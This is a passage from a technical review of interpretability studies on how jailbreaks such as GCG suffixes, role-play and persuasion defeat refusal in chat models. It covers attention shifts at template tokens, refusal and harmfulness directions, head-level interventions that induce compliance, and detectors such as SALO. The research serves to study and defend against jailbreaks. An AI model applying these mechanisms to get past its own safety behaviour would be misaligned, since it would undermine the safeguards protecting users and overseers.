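contribution = sum of (attention weight on token i) × (what the head reads from token i, projected onto r)

Because of the causal mask, the second factor is the same for the request tokens with and without the suffix, so the request's part of the sum can shrink only if its attention weights shrink. The weights add up to 1, so any weight the suffix gains comes from other tokens. For example, if a word would contribute 5 at full weight and a head gives it a weight of 0.8, it contributes 4. If a suffix reduces the weight to 0.2, the contribution falls to 1. In the toy model of refusal, where the template tokens receive g × h, this is the case in which the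 suffix lowers g.

However, Arditi and colleagues only observed the eight heads and did not restore their normal attention in an attacked run to see whether the model would refuse again. They also chose the heads by their contribution to ordinary refusals, so the set could easily leave out a head that pushes against refusal only when the suffix is present. They describe the analysis as incomplete and note that it covers only one model and one suffix, because they had trouble finding suffixes that worked across many requests and models.

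### Whether the model still represents the harm

An earlier study, *Representation Engineering* (2023), seems to contradict the Qwen result. It used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers added a handwritten jailbreak or an optimized suffix, although the model refused only 65% of harmful instructions with the jailbreak and 16% with the suffix. They concluded that mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones does not explain why the model complies. Arditi and colleagues note the contrast with their own finding that a suffix strongly suppresses the refusal direction.

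The two results are compatible for at least two reasons. First, the measures differ. If a suffix lowers harmful requests' scores along some direction from 10 to 4, and harmless requests score 0, a threshold of 2 still separates the groups perfectly even though the signal has fallen by more than half. Second, the two directions may represent different things, since a model can have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. The studies also used different models and suffixes, so even a real disagreement would be hard to trace to one cause.

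Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found suppression and persistence in the same models. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to extract the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then compared plain requests that the model refused with successful attacks on the same requests, made with GCG and several other methods. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 gave a usable pair.

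They traced the direction back through the attention heads. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less under attack than on the plain request, while a similar number in the middle layers contributed more. Across the middle and later layers they examined, the average size of the heads' activations fell from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama-2 (56% remained) and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3 (72% remained). These averages ignore sign, so a push against refusal counts as much as a push towards it, and the remaining refusal signal could be smaller than the percentages suggest.

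Yin and colleagues also divided each head's activation among the tokens it came from. The tokens of the original request had similar effects on both groups of heads. The tokens added by the attack lowered activation in the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised it by about as much in the strengthened ones. In the suppressed heads, the added text apparently pushes against refusal, which is closer to the toy model's e than to a loss of attention to the request. Both can happen in the same head, because a suffix that takes attention from the request also contributes its own content in place of the request's.

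### Cutting the path from suffix to template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues test the role of attention by intervening on it, in a study now published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B come from 300 separate searches and include strings from intermediate stages of those searches. The collection is far larger than a single suffix, but many of the suffixes are related.

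The main method is attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information from one group of tokens to another. In every layer, the researcher sets the attention scores between the two groups to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. The weights on the blocked tokens become 0, and those on the remaining tokens grow so that the total is still 1. Unlike patching, the method needs no second prompt.

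Ben-Tov and colleagues sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one path at a time. When they cut the path from the suffix to the template tokens, the model almost always refused. Cutting the path from the suffix to other later tokens, such as the affirmative opening of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

Part of this result is certain in advance, for the same reason that patching the request tokens has no effect. After the cut, the template tokens can attend only to the opening markers, the request and one another, as in the plain prompt, except that they are 20 tokens further from the request. The first token of the reply should therefore have nearly the same probabilities as without the suffix, and the model normally refuses the plain request. The experiment is more informative about the rest of the reply, because later reply tokens can still attend to the suffix directly.

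Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by forcing the reply to start with blank spaces, random punctuation, extra template tokens or the word "Sure". The attack still failed in nearly every case after they cut the path. They also started replies with a full affirmative phrase, the kind of text that the GCG search aims for. For most suffixes, the cut then made more than 60% of the attacks fail. The template tokens therefore take in something from the suffix that affects how the model continues, beyond producing an agreeable opening. In most attacks, the model cannot make up for losing this by attending directly to the suffix during the reply.

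Knockout removes everything the template tokens receive from the suffix. The result shows that the attack needs this path, but it doesn't separate effects specific to an optimized suffix from those an ordinary sentence in the same place would also have.

### Patching failed attacks with successful ones

The patching experiment on the 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks tests whether activity at the template tokens is also sufficient for the attack. Copying the successful run's attention outputs at these tokens guarantees only the first token of the reply. The patched model still gave a harmful reply in most cases, even though the prompt contained the failed suffix. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly, and patching further into the reply added little.

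They attribute the restored jailbreak to information from the suffix, but the attention output they patch combines contributions from all earlier tokens. In the successful run, the template tokens receive more from the suffix and less from the request, and the patch copies both changes together. The patch therefore cannot show which change is necessary for the model to comply.

More importantly, this experiment compares failed attacks with successful ones, rather than plain requests with attacked ones, so the comparison can't reveal any weakening of refusal that both attacks cause. The experiment also includes no run in which the model complies without an attack. It can support a claim about what makes a suffix succeed, but extending that claim to the model's ordinary failures requires other evidence.

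### Measuring how far the suffix dominates

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. In each layer, this output is the sum of the weighted contributions from all tokens up to that point, added up over the heads. The dominance score of a group of tokens, such as the suffix, compares the group's part of the sum with the whole:

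dominance = (group's contribution · total output) / (total output · total output)

The scores of all groups add up to 1, but a single score can be above 1 or below 0. Suppose the total output is (4, 0), with (5, 1) coming from the suffix and (−1, −1) from the request. The suffix scores 20/16 = 1.25, and the request scores −4/16 = −0.25 because its contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the total. The score measures how much a group contributes to the output, regardless of how the output affects refusal.

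In one example, they compared a row of exclamation marks with a successful GCG suffix after the same harmful instruction. The GCG suffix dominated the output after about layer 15, while the instruction's contribution faded from about layer 7. They then took 30 harmful instructions and added six kinds of text to each:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about an animal
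- directions about style
- forceful demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- handwritten jailbreaks that demand compliance
- GCG suffixes, 100 in all

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix, including the handwritten jailbreaks, and reduced the instruction's contribution much further. Their dominance remained unusually high when the researchers attached the same kinds of text to harmless instructions, so it does not depend on a harmful request.

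Dominance also varies among GCG suffixes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues compared it with universality, the share of the 741 harmful instructions on which a suffix succeeds. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance. The two measures were not correlated in the first and last layers. With 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation reached 0.62 in layer 21. The confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow because suffixes from the same search are not independent.

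A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not merely a by-product of successful jailbreaks. But this also means that a suffix can strongly dominate the template tokens and still fail, so what the suffix contributes must matter as well as how much. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured the size of the contribution and leave open how its direction relates to those found in earlier work, such as the refusal direction. They also did not investigate what the MLPs do.

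Arditi and colleagues picked the suffix in their Qwen study because it worked on many requests. In Gemma, such suffixes tend to be the most dominant, so the shift of attention in Qwen may be stronger than an average GCG suffix would cause. The findings may not extend to optimized strings elsewhere in a prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also considers strings placed before the request, where they can alter the activations of the request itself.

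### Weakening the strongest attention links

If the attack depends on unusually strong attention from the template tokens, weakening the strongest links should block it with little effect on ordinary use. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this on three models. During each run, they ranked all contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require knowing which part of the prompt is the suffix, so they could apply it unchanged to harmless prompts.

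| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on AlpacaEval, in points | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −1.6 | −0.6 |

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The three models have identical starting figures because the researchers assembled 1,500 attack prompts for each model, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% had been borderline. The match therefore does not show that the models are equally vulnerable. The figures after the intervention measure how many attacks in this mixture still succeed, not how often GCG would succeed against a protected model in practice.

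This is the most direct evidence that the attack relies on something that matters little for ordinary prompts. The effect also appeared outside Gemma, although it was weaker in the larger Llama model. But the tests covered only GCG prompts, general requests and exam questions. They did not include plain harmful requests that the models accept, so they don't show whether weakening the same links would prevent any of those failures. In the toy model, removing e would not prevent them.

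### An unusual route to the ordinary refusal signal

These experiments are useful to an auditor who wants to understand the attack, because they identify a path that the attack needs and an intervention on that path that stops most of the attacks. They may not explain why a model misbehaves without an attack. Ordinary text rarely dominates the template tokens as GCG suffixes do, and a plain request has no suffix to draw attention away. If a model complies with a plain harmful request, the cause probably lies elsewhere. For example, the request's own activations might contain too little information about harm, or the heads might read that information but write too weak a refusal signal. A long, innocent document after a harmful request could conceivably draw attention away similarly, and the dominance score would be a simple way to check.

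Yet the suffix acts, through attention, on a part of the model that matters for every request. Arditi and colleagues derived the refusal direction without using any attack, and the eight heads they examined are those that contribute most to it on plain harmful requests. The direction in Qwen 1.8B comes from layer 15 of 24, so the overlap between attack and ordinary refusal is more informative than an overlap at the end of the network, where everything must pass through the final vector. The evidence for the complete chain, from the suffix through attention to the refusal direction, still combines results from different models, since the Gemma study did not measure how the suffix's contribution aligns with that direction.

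*Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* concludes in its 2026 workshop abstract that refusal is causally localized, but in a later abstract that it is distributed.

Yin and colleagues provide some evidence that components found by comparison with attacks also matter without an attack. They took plain harmful requests, almost all of which the models refused, and pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal. With eight heads changed, Llama-3 complied with 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. When the same change was applied to about 20 randomly chosen heads, they complied with only 4.0% and 10.2%. Ordinary refusals evidently depend on these few early heads, or at least can be overridden by a strong push there.

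Unlike the transfer test, however, the experiment breaks refusals instead of restoring them. Interference at many places in a model may stop a refusal, but only one of those places may be at fault in a given ordinary failure. The intervention also subtracted a calculated vector instead of copying activations from a real run, so it may have produced activations that no prompt would produce. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is sufficient for compliance, and leave open whether real attacks also use other pathways.

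## Patching between matched harmful and harmless requests

Researchers can study how a model refuses without a jailbreak by patching activations between a harmful request and a similar harmless one. In 2023, two of the researchers who later described the refusal direction did this with Llama-2-7B-chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending in words such as "bomb" or "pie", and copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. Two of the strong effects were predictable. Copying an early layer's vector at the object's position in effect changed the requested object from a harmless one to a harmful one, and copying a late layer's vector at the last position transferred the finished output.

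A third, unexpected effect appeared in layers 5 to 15 at the first template token after the request. Patching layer 9 there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, but its refusal was still about pies. The copied vector apparently carried information about harm without the identity of the object. Six attention heads supplied much of this signal, and patching them alone could induce refusals, although clear refusals required doubling the heads' output. Suppressing these heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so other pathways could also trigger refusal.

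### From the harmful word to the reply

Hu and colleagues mapped the same process in more detail, using pairs that differ in a single word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one at one token position and three consecutive layers at a time. They scored each patch by its refusal loss, which is low when the model is likely to open with "I'm sorry":

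refusal loss = −log(probability of the opening "I'm sorry")

The loss alone can be misleading because, at some positions, the patch made "I'm" more likely but the model continued with "I'm happy" instead of refusing. So they also let the model write its reply and marked the positions where it produced a full refusal.

At the harmful word, patching had a strong effect from the shallow layers onwards, as expected, since the two inputs differ there. At the next token, the question mark, patching the shallow layers did almost nothing, but patching the middle layers had the strongest effect. Both prompts contain the same question mark, so any difference there must have come from the harmful word through attention. Hu and colleagues call this position the refusal onset and conclude that the model constructs its refusal there. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at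 the last one.

They then repeated the experiment with 40 pairs and calculated how often a patch at each layer and position relative to the harmful word produced a refusal. Again, the further a token was from the harmful word, the deeper the layers at which patching worked. Maps looked similar for three more pairs in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, including one that contrasted hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi with identifying it.

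Using 160 pairs, they compared the onset directly with the last token in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Patching one token across three layers in Llama produced refusals in more than 60% of cases at the onset and about 30% at the last token. With a window of six tokens, patching at the last position produced slightly more refusals than patching at the onset. They attribute this to the requests being so short that a six-token window at the end also covers the onset.

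The lower rate at the last token does not necessarily mean the refusal signal is weaker there. A vector copied at the onset can influence every later position, including all the template tokens. A vector copied at the last position can determine the first token of the reply, but later tokens can still attend to an otherwise unchanged harmless prompt. Replies that start with "I'm" and continue with "happy" are to be expected from such a patch. The experiment therefore shows where a small patch has the most influence, which may not be where the signal is strongest.

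### What a suffix comparison leaves out

A suffix doesn't change the activations at the tokens of the request before it, so patching between a plain request and the same request with a suffix would miss the effects at the harmful word and at the question mark after it. It could detect only the later part of the pattern, at the template tokens.

How much of the refusal process happens before the suffix depends on the request and the model. In "How to make a bomb?", the process starts within the request, so a suffix cannot change its onset. If a request ends with the harmful word, the next token is a template token in the plain prompt and a suffix token in the attacked one. In the Llama-2 experiment, the unexpected signal was at a template token, which would come after any suffix, so a suffix could interfere with the signal. There is good evidence that refusal takes shape before the suffix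 for requests like those of Hu and colleagues, but this is not a general rule.

Matched harmful and harmless requests contain no attack, so patching between them cannot reveal the shift of attention towards the suffix that other researchers found in Qwen and Gemma. To connect the two findings, a researcher could copy the onset activations from a harmful request into a harmless one that has a successful jailbreak suffix. If this produced fewer refusals than the same patch with a control suffix, the attack would be preventing later tokens from using the upstream signal.

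### A detector for the upstream signal

Hu and colleagues did not patch any attacked runs. They hypothesize that jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal at the last token, while the earlier signal often persists. A suffix comes after the request, so the signal at the request tokens is certain to persist. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, calls the same result "structural, not a measurement" for a related attack that forces the reply to begin with "Sure, here is". It is less clear whether the signal can still be used to detect an attack, or whether it survives jailbreaks that place text before the request.

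Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). It takes the activations of a band of middle layers at every token, scans them with filters that each cover three layers and two, three or five tokens, and keeps each filter's strongest response. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set in which many harmless questions sound dangerous.

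They tested it on GCG and on AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak text, and compared it with four other defences. The linear probe is a simple classifier applied to activations. SmoothLLM runs the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt, the perplexity filter flags improbable text, and GradSafe uses gradients. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that each method detected, except in the first row, which shows how often the attack failed with no defence.

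| | Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed anyway | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.6 | 3.2 | 88.3 | 54.4 |
| SALO | 88.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 99.2 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 94.6 | 82.0 | 55.8 | 1.6 | 80.6 | 72.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 67.2 |
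| GradSafe | 17.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 76.4 | 76.0 |

SALO is the only method that detected more than 85% of both attacks on all three models. On Mistral, it beat the linear probe on GCG by 25.5 points, although Hu and colleagues describe a margin of up to 75%.

The AutoDAN results are more informative because AutoDAN's text need not follow the request, and the causal mask then gives no guarantee. The GCG results are harder to interpret because the detection rates appear to include attacks that failed. On Llama, GCG succeeded on 11.7% of the prompts and SALO missed 14.6%, so the missed prompts could include every successful attack. On Mistral, GCG succeeded on 55.4% and SALO missed 3.5%, so SALO must have caught at least 94% of the successful attacks.

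SALO also depends on the model recognizing the harm. Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss requests encoded in a format such as Base64 if the model fails to decode them, but they give no detection rates for such inputs.

### Whether detection confirms the mechanism

Hu and colleagues think SALO's success validates their account of refusal. The support is indirect, because SALO reads the whole prompt, including the suffix and the template tokens. It flagged 99.0% of plain harmful requests on Qwen but 88.3% of GCG prompts. If both sets contain the same requests, the tokens after the request must account for the drop, so the score on a GCG prompt does not come only from the upstream signal. Scoring only the request tokens would remove the suffix's influence, but the GCG result would just repeat the result for plain requests.

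Hu and colleagues built two simpler detectors for comparison, both of which measure activations along the average difference between unsafe and harmless prompts. The one that reads only the last token caught 50.4% of plain harmful requests on Qwen but none of the GCG prompts, which fits the claim that the attack suppresses the final signal. On Llama, the rate fell from 13.3% to 0.4%, but the low rate on GCG prompts could be misleading because the detector also missed most plain harmful requests.

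The other version averages over all tokens. It caught every GCG and AutoDAN prompt on both models, but only 26% of plain harmful requests on Qwen and 32% on Llama. On XSTest, it separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance. It was probably detecting the attack text rather than harm. The perplexity filter, which uses no information about the model's refusal process, also caught every GCG prompt.

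Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem with classifiers trained on last-token activations. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on prompts from their training datasets, but one for Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 41.7% of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar dataset. When the researchers replaced the harmful words but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. Paraphrasing the prompts removed most of these errors. When asked directly, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly, so the weakness was in what the classifiers had learned, not in the models' ability to recognize harm.

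SALO, a different detector, separates harmful from harmless prompts well on XSTest, so it probably does not only recognize alarming words, but the test does not rule out a reliance on sentence form. When Hu and colleagues restricted the Llama detector to single layers and positions, it still caught 80.0% of GCG and 98.0% of AutoDAN prompts. It therefore did not need information about how the signal moves across tokens and layers, which also weakens the link between detection and the pattern they found by patching. But taking the average response instead of the strongest one reduced AutoDAN detection from 100% to 0%, which supports the claim that the useful signal is confined to a few places.

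### Harmful words and harmful requests

Changing "bomb" to "cake" also changes the topic, so the effect at the next token could come from a representation of harm or from information about the word "bomb" that later layers use to decide whether to refuse. A refusal score cannot distinguish these explanations, since the model would refuse either way. Llama-2's refusals about pies suggest that information about harm can move separately from information about the object, at least in that model.

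Kwon tested the effects of alarming words and actual harm separately in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four groups of 120 prompts. The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process, but only 8% of ordinary harmless ones. The two harmless groups come from different datasets, so part of that gap may reflect style. SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily, refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without them. Refusal in these models depends mainly on harm, though alarming words also contribute.

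These results describe behaviour but do not identify what the activations at the onset represent. A better test would use pairs that keep the alarming word but change whether the request is harmful. If patching at the onset still produced refusals, word recognition alone could not explain the effect.

### From causing a refusal to explaining its failure

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches provide evidence of sufficiency and do not identify all the components that refusal needs. An activation that makes a model refuse a cake recipe can cause refusal, but the reason the model accepts some harmful request could still lie elsewhere. In the toy model of refusal, these pairs vary the harm signal h but not the ordinary weakness n. If the model accepts a harmful request because h is low, the onset is a sensible place to look. If h is normal and n cancels it later, the onset would look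 normal and the model would still comply.

Patching the activation at the onset from a refused request into an accepted one could tell these cases apart, but the test needs a control that patches from a harmless request instead. In the attack that forces an affirmative opening, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts, which restored refusal in 100% of cases. The average from harmless prompts had the same effect, because the patch had only interrupted the attack and left the model to refuse by default. This is less of a concern for Hu and colleagues' original experiment, where the model complies by default and patches at many positions had no effect.

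### Whether training changes the location

The location of refusal within a model may also depend on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first trained the models to imitate example replies, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third, ORPO, trained the models to prefer one reply over another. The researchers then patched activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 256 pairs.

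In all nine models, the effect peaked in late layers, but the components responsible differed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33 on the normalized scale). With added reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). With ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, imitation and ORPO spread the effect across many components, while reasoning concentrated it in a few MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

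The late peak does not contradict the middle-layer onset that Hu and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also found that the effective layers become deeper towards the end of the prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues report effects by layer and component, not by token position. Nguyen and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether training moves the onset. They also examined individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, which would favour late components.

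The differences between components are suggestive, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. ORPO used 11,179 training prompts and the other methods used 20,000, so its results may partly reflect the data. When a run of the ORPO-trained Gemma model was repeated, its responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts (7%) switched between refusal and compliance. The ranking of components was also unstable in some models when the researchers resampled the prompts. An auditor should therefore repeat the localization on the model being examined, even if a detailed map already exists for another version of the same base model.

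## Attacked requests compared with requests accepted without an attack

Chat models accept some plain harmful requests without any jailbreak. These failures bear most directly on a model's dispositions, but comparisons with attacked prompts and matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests both leave them out. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such requests for the open chat models Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and compared their activations with those from refused requests and successful jailbreaks. Their evidence comes from measuring activations and adding directions to them, not from patching between runs.

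### The end of the instruction and the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last template token and at the instruction token, which is the last token of the user's message. Attention can carry information from the whole request to both positions.

The researchers compared these positions because of a behavioural test in which they deleted the template tokens after the user's message, so that the model had to begin its reply from the instruction token. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The researchers suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process the template tokens. That is a stronger claim than the figures support, since all three models still refused most of the requests. Deleting the tokens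 also removes the marker that ends the user's turn, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of the drop.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from patching that refusal depends mostly on instruction tokens in early layers and more on template tokens in middle layers.

### Where accepted harmful requests fall

To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted, and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations of the two correctly handled groups to obtain two cluster centres for each layer and position. They then scored each wrongly handled request by its position relative to these centres:

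score = cosine similarity to the refused harmful centre − cosine similarity to the accepted harmless centre

If an accepted harmful request has a similarity of 0.80 to the first centre and 0.65 to the second, its score is 0.15, and it counts as closer to the refused harmful requests. With a negative score, it would count as closer to the accepted harmless ones.

At the instruction token, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had wrongly accepted a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. This grouping by behaviour appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring positions, and the instruction token was the only one where both kinds of error grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

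The result at the last template token is partly unavoidable, since the reply starts from there. The result at the instruction token is more informative because it suggests that many of these failures happen even though the model has encoded something that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

The accepted and refused requests come largely from different collections. The refused examples came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The models refused almost everything in those two, so most of the accepted examples had to come from SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of topics. The accepted requests therefore lack the closely matched refused counterparts that patching would need.

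### A question that reverses the expected answer

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the instruction token. They calculated a refusal direction in a similar way at the last template token. Adding either direction to a model's activations on harmless requests could make it refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, but two different directions could still represent the same concept.

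They therefore designed a reply-inversion task, in which harmfulness and refusal predict opposite answers. After the request, they added a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a harmless request look harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should leave it as "No".

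Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction left the model's judgment unchanged. Other versions of the question gave similar results. This is causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request, not only whether it refuses.

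The experiment provides less evidence about the refusal direction. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the research, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to the added question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act by producing refusal words directly. They also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the instruction. This difference in placement could explain part of the contrast. A further experiment reduces this concern. When they took directions from several positions and applied them all before the question, the one from the instruction token changed the answer most often in Qwen2 and Llama 3.

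The harmfulness direction also depends on the type of harm. Researchers tried to make hateful or violent requests look harmless to Qwen2 by subtracting a direction calculated from one category of requests. Subtracting the direction for the same category produced "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for an average over all categories. A low reading along one harmfulness direction can therefore mean that the request involves a kind of harm the direction doesn't capture.

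### Reading harmfulness at the end of a suffix

Zhao and colleagues define the instruction token as the last token of the user's message, which in an attacked request is the last token of the optimized suffix. The suffix cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, but it can change the information that reaches its last token from them. A harmfulness signal at that position is therefore informative, because the suffix could have removed it.

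Reading the activation at the suffix's last token has a different drawback, because the activation also contains information about that token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) calculated a harm direction at the last instruction token in 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. The identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation along that direction in 71 of the runs, but only 3% to 5% in the other four.

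A difference in punctuation may be responsible. Among the instructions used to calculate the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction that distinguishes words from punctuation marks would separate these groups quite well without representing harm. The refusal direction, read at the last template token, was less affected, and the last instruction token explained 19% to 57% of the variation.

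Chang and colleagues studied much smaller models than Zhao and colleagues did. Punctuation alone would not easily explain the reply-inversion results, but it could still distort the cluster scores. The example suffix that Zhao and colleagues print ends in a word without punctuation, which might be enough to move an activation towards the harmful side if their request collections differ in the same way. Attaching the same suffixes to harmless requests would show how much of the score comes from the suffix.

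### GCG, persuasion and prompt templates

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that labels a prompt harmful when its cluster score at the instruction token, averaged over all layers, is positive. They applied it to three kinds of successful jailbreak: GCG suffixes, requests rewritten with persuasion techniques, and handwritten templates into which an attacker inserts a request. They also applied it to plain requests that the model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of each group that the detector labelled harmful.

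| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Accepted harmful request, no attack | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Refused harmless request, no attack | 0.0 | 21.5 | 8.4 |

The GCG prompts almost always kept a positive harmfulness score. Persuasion removed the positive score much more often, possibly because it rewrites the request itself. The effect of prompt templates depended on the model. In a separate analysis of both positions, Zhao and colleagues found that successful attacks other than persuasion generally had a negative refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high.

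In Llama 2, GCG attacks therefore resemble harmful requests accepted without an attack: in both, harmfulness is represented and refusal is absent. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two are only partly alike. The detector labelled nearly all GCG prompts harmful, but it missed 41% of the accepted plain requests in Llama 3 and 45% in Qwen2. If the missing harmfulness signal helps cause those failures, a GCG comparison would be a poor model of them.

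The detector may also have missed harm that the models did represent. Its harmful centre came from only 100 examples, and harmfulness directions vary between categories. When tested with Qwen2 on a different collection of prompts, it recognized 21.5% of the sexual content at first and 94.1% after the researchers added a few examples from that category. The unattacked failures in Llama 3 and Qwen2 could therefore include some requests whose harm the detector missed, as well as requests whose harm the model did not represent.

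The agreement in Llama 2 is less impressive than it looks in the table, because its detector tends to label unfamiliar text as harmful, and unreadable suffixes are unfamiliar. It flagged 64.7% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, compared with 16.5% for Llama 3's detector and 19.9% for Qwen2's. The 100% figure for GCG in Qwen2 is therefore more convincing, although it also lacks a comparison with harmless requests that carry the same suffixes.

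### The same end state from different causes

The two kinds of failure may have different causes even where both leave harmfulness represented and refusal absent. In the toy model of refusal, for example, the attacked run and the unattacked failure have the same harm signal and final score but different causes.

Real models reach this end state in several ways. In the attack that forces a reply to begin with "Sure, here is", Kwon found that a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt coexisted with compliance in 95% to 100% of cases. The forced words caused the compliance. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also leaves the harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. Here the changed weights cause the compliance, and the prompt contains no attack.

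Readable role-play can produce the pattern too. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They put both into the same role-play text and measured how much of the usual difference between them remained:

remaining contrast = (role-play difference · plain difference) / (plain difference · plain difference)

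A value of 1 means that the difference between harmful and harmless requests along its usual direction is as strong as without role-play, and 0 means that there is no difference along that direction. In three model families, the difference stayed strong at the request and weakened at the template tokens that open the reply. It was also weaker for requests that the model accepted because of the role-play than for those it still refused. Some of the role-play text came before the request, so the causal mask does not guarantee that the difference survives at the request.

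Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed selected changes at those template tokens, and refusals returned. This shows that the late change matters for role-play attacks, but not that a suffix or an ordinary weakness produces it through the same attention heads or MLPs.

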